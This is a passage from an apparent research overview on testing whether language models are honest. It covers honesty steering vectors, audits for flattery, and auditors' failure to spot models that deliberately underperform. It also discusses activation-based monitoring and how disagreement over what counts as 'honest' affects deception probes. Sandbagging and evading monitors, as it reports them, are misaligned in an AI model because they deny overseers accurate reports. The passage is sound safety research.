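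Steering towards honesty cut the audits' success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues built the steering vector from honest and dishonest responses, but the steered models often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have. A false confession isn't honest under either the literal or the broad version of honesty, so the vector didn't simply strengthen honesty.

Even a successful audit leaves much of the check undone, because the agent only has to name the behaviour, such as flattery, and doesn't have to say which cases it covers. Other behaviours may be even harder to find. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the auditors could not reliably identify models that deliberately underperformed.

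The need for checks on activations is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to understand networks fully to work that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Tools that turn activations into text now support some of Anthropic's monitoring, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

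### When people disagree about the boundary

All of this assumes there is a right answer to check against. But people disagree about whether the car seller was dishonest, just as they disagree about whether chess is a sport, and some would change their minds if asked again. If "honest" has no single boundary, it seems no check could show that a model has put it in the right place.

Smith and colleagues considered whether "harmful intent" might be a fuzzy idea that depends on the values of the people who label the data, which could explain why no small group of SAE features captured it. But they noted that plain probes would then be surprisingly good at generalising. The probes' success suggests that different labellers have much the same idea of harmful intent. It can't show that they agree about hard cases, because each prompt in these datasets has just one label, harmful or harmless.

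A checker could test only the cases that fall on the same side of every reasonable boundary. The model would have to accept plain truths and reject plain lies, but it could accept or reject the seller's answer. This minimum standard is workable and would catch many serious failures. However, the literal and broad versions would both pass, so a company could approve a chatbot that constantly misleads its customers.

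Another reply is to choose a boundary that suits the purpose. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that deception is several different things, and that organisations should decide which kinds threaten them. A single general probe improved AUC by only 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each kind of deception improved it by 0.108. They chose those probes with hindsight, but tests on artificial data suggested that a checker who knew the kind of deception in advance could do as well. Kramár and colleagues also had to choose a boundary, and set each probe's threshold by counting a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack. A different weighting would have moved the boundary, even if everyone agreed about which requests were attacks.

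A checker could also treat the disagreement as part of the target, and test whether the model is less certain about statements that divide people. This requires many judgements, since measuring an even split to within ten percentage points takes about 96 people. As with the votes on chess, the result would still mix doubt with disagreement.

The disagreement may matter less if the model stores honesty as overlapping sets. A checker could then test "true" and "not misleading" separately and report that the model has the first property but lacks the second, without deciding which of them "honest" requires. People would also disagree about what counts as misleading, but they could argue about particular statements, such as the car seller's, instead of about honesty as a whole.
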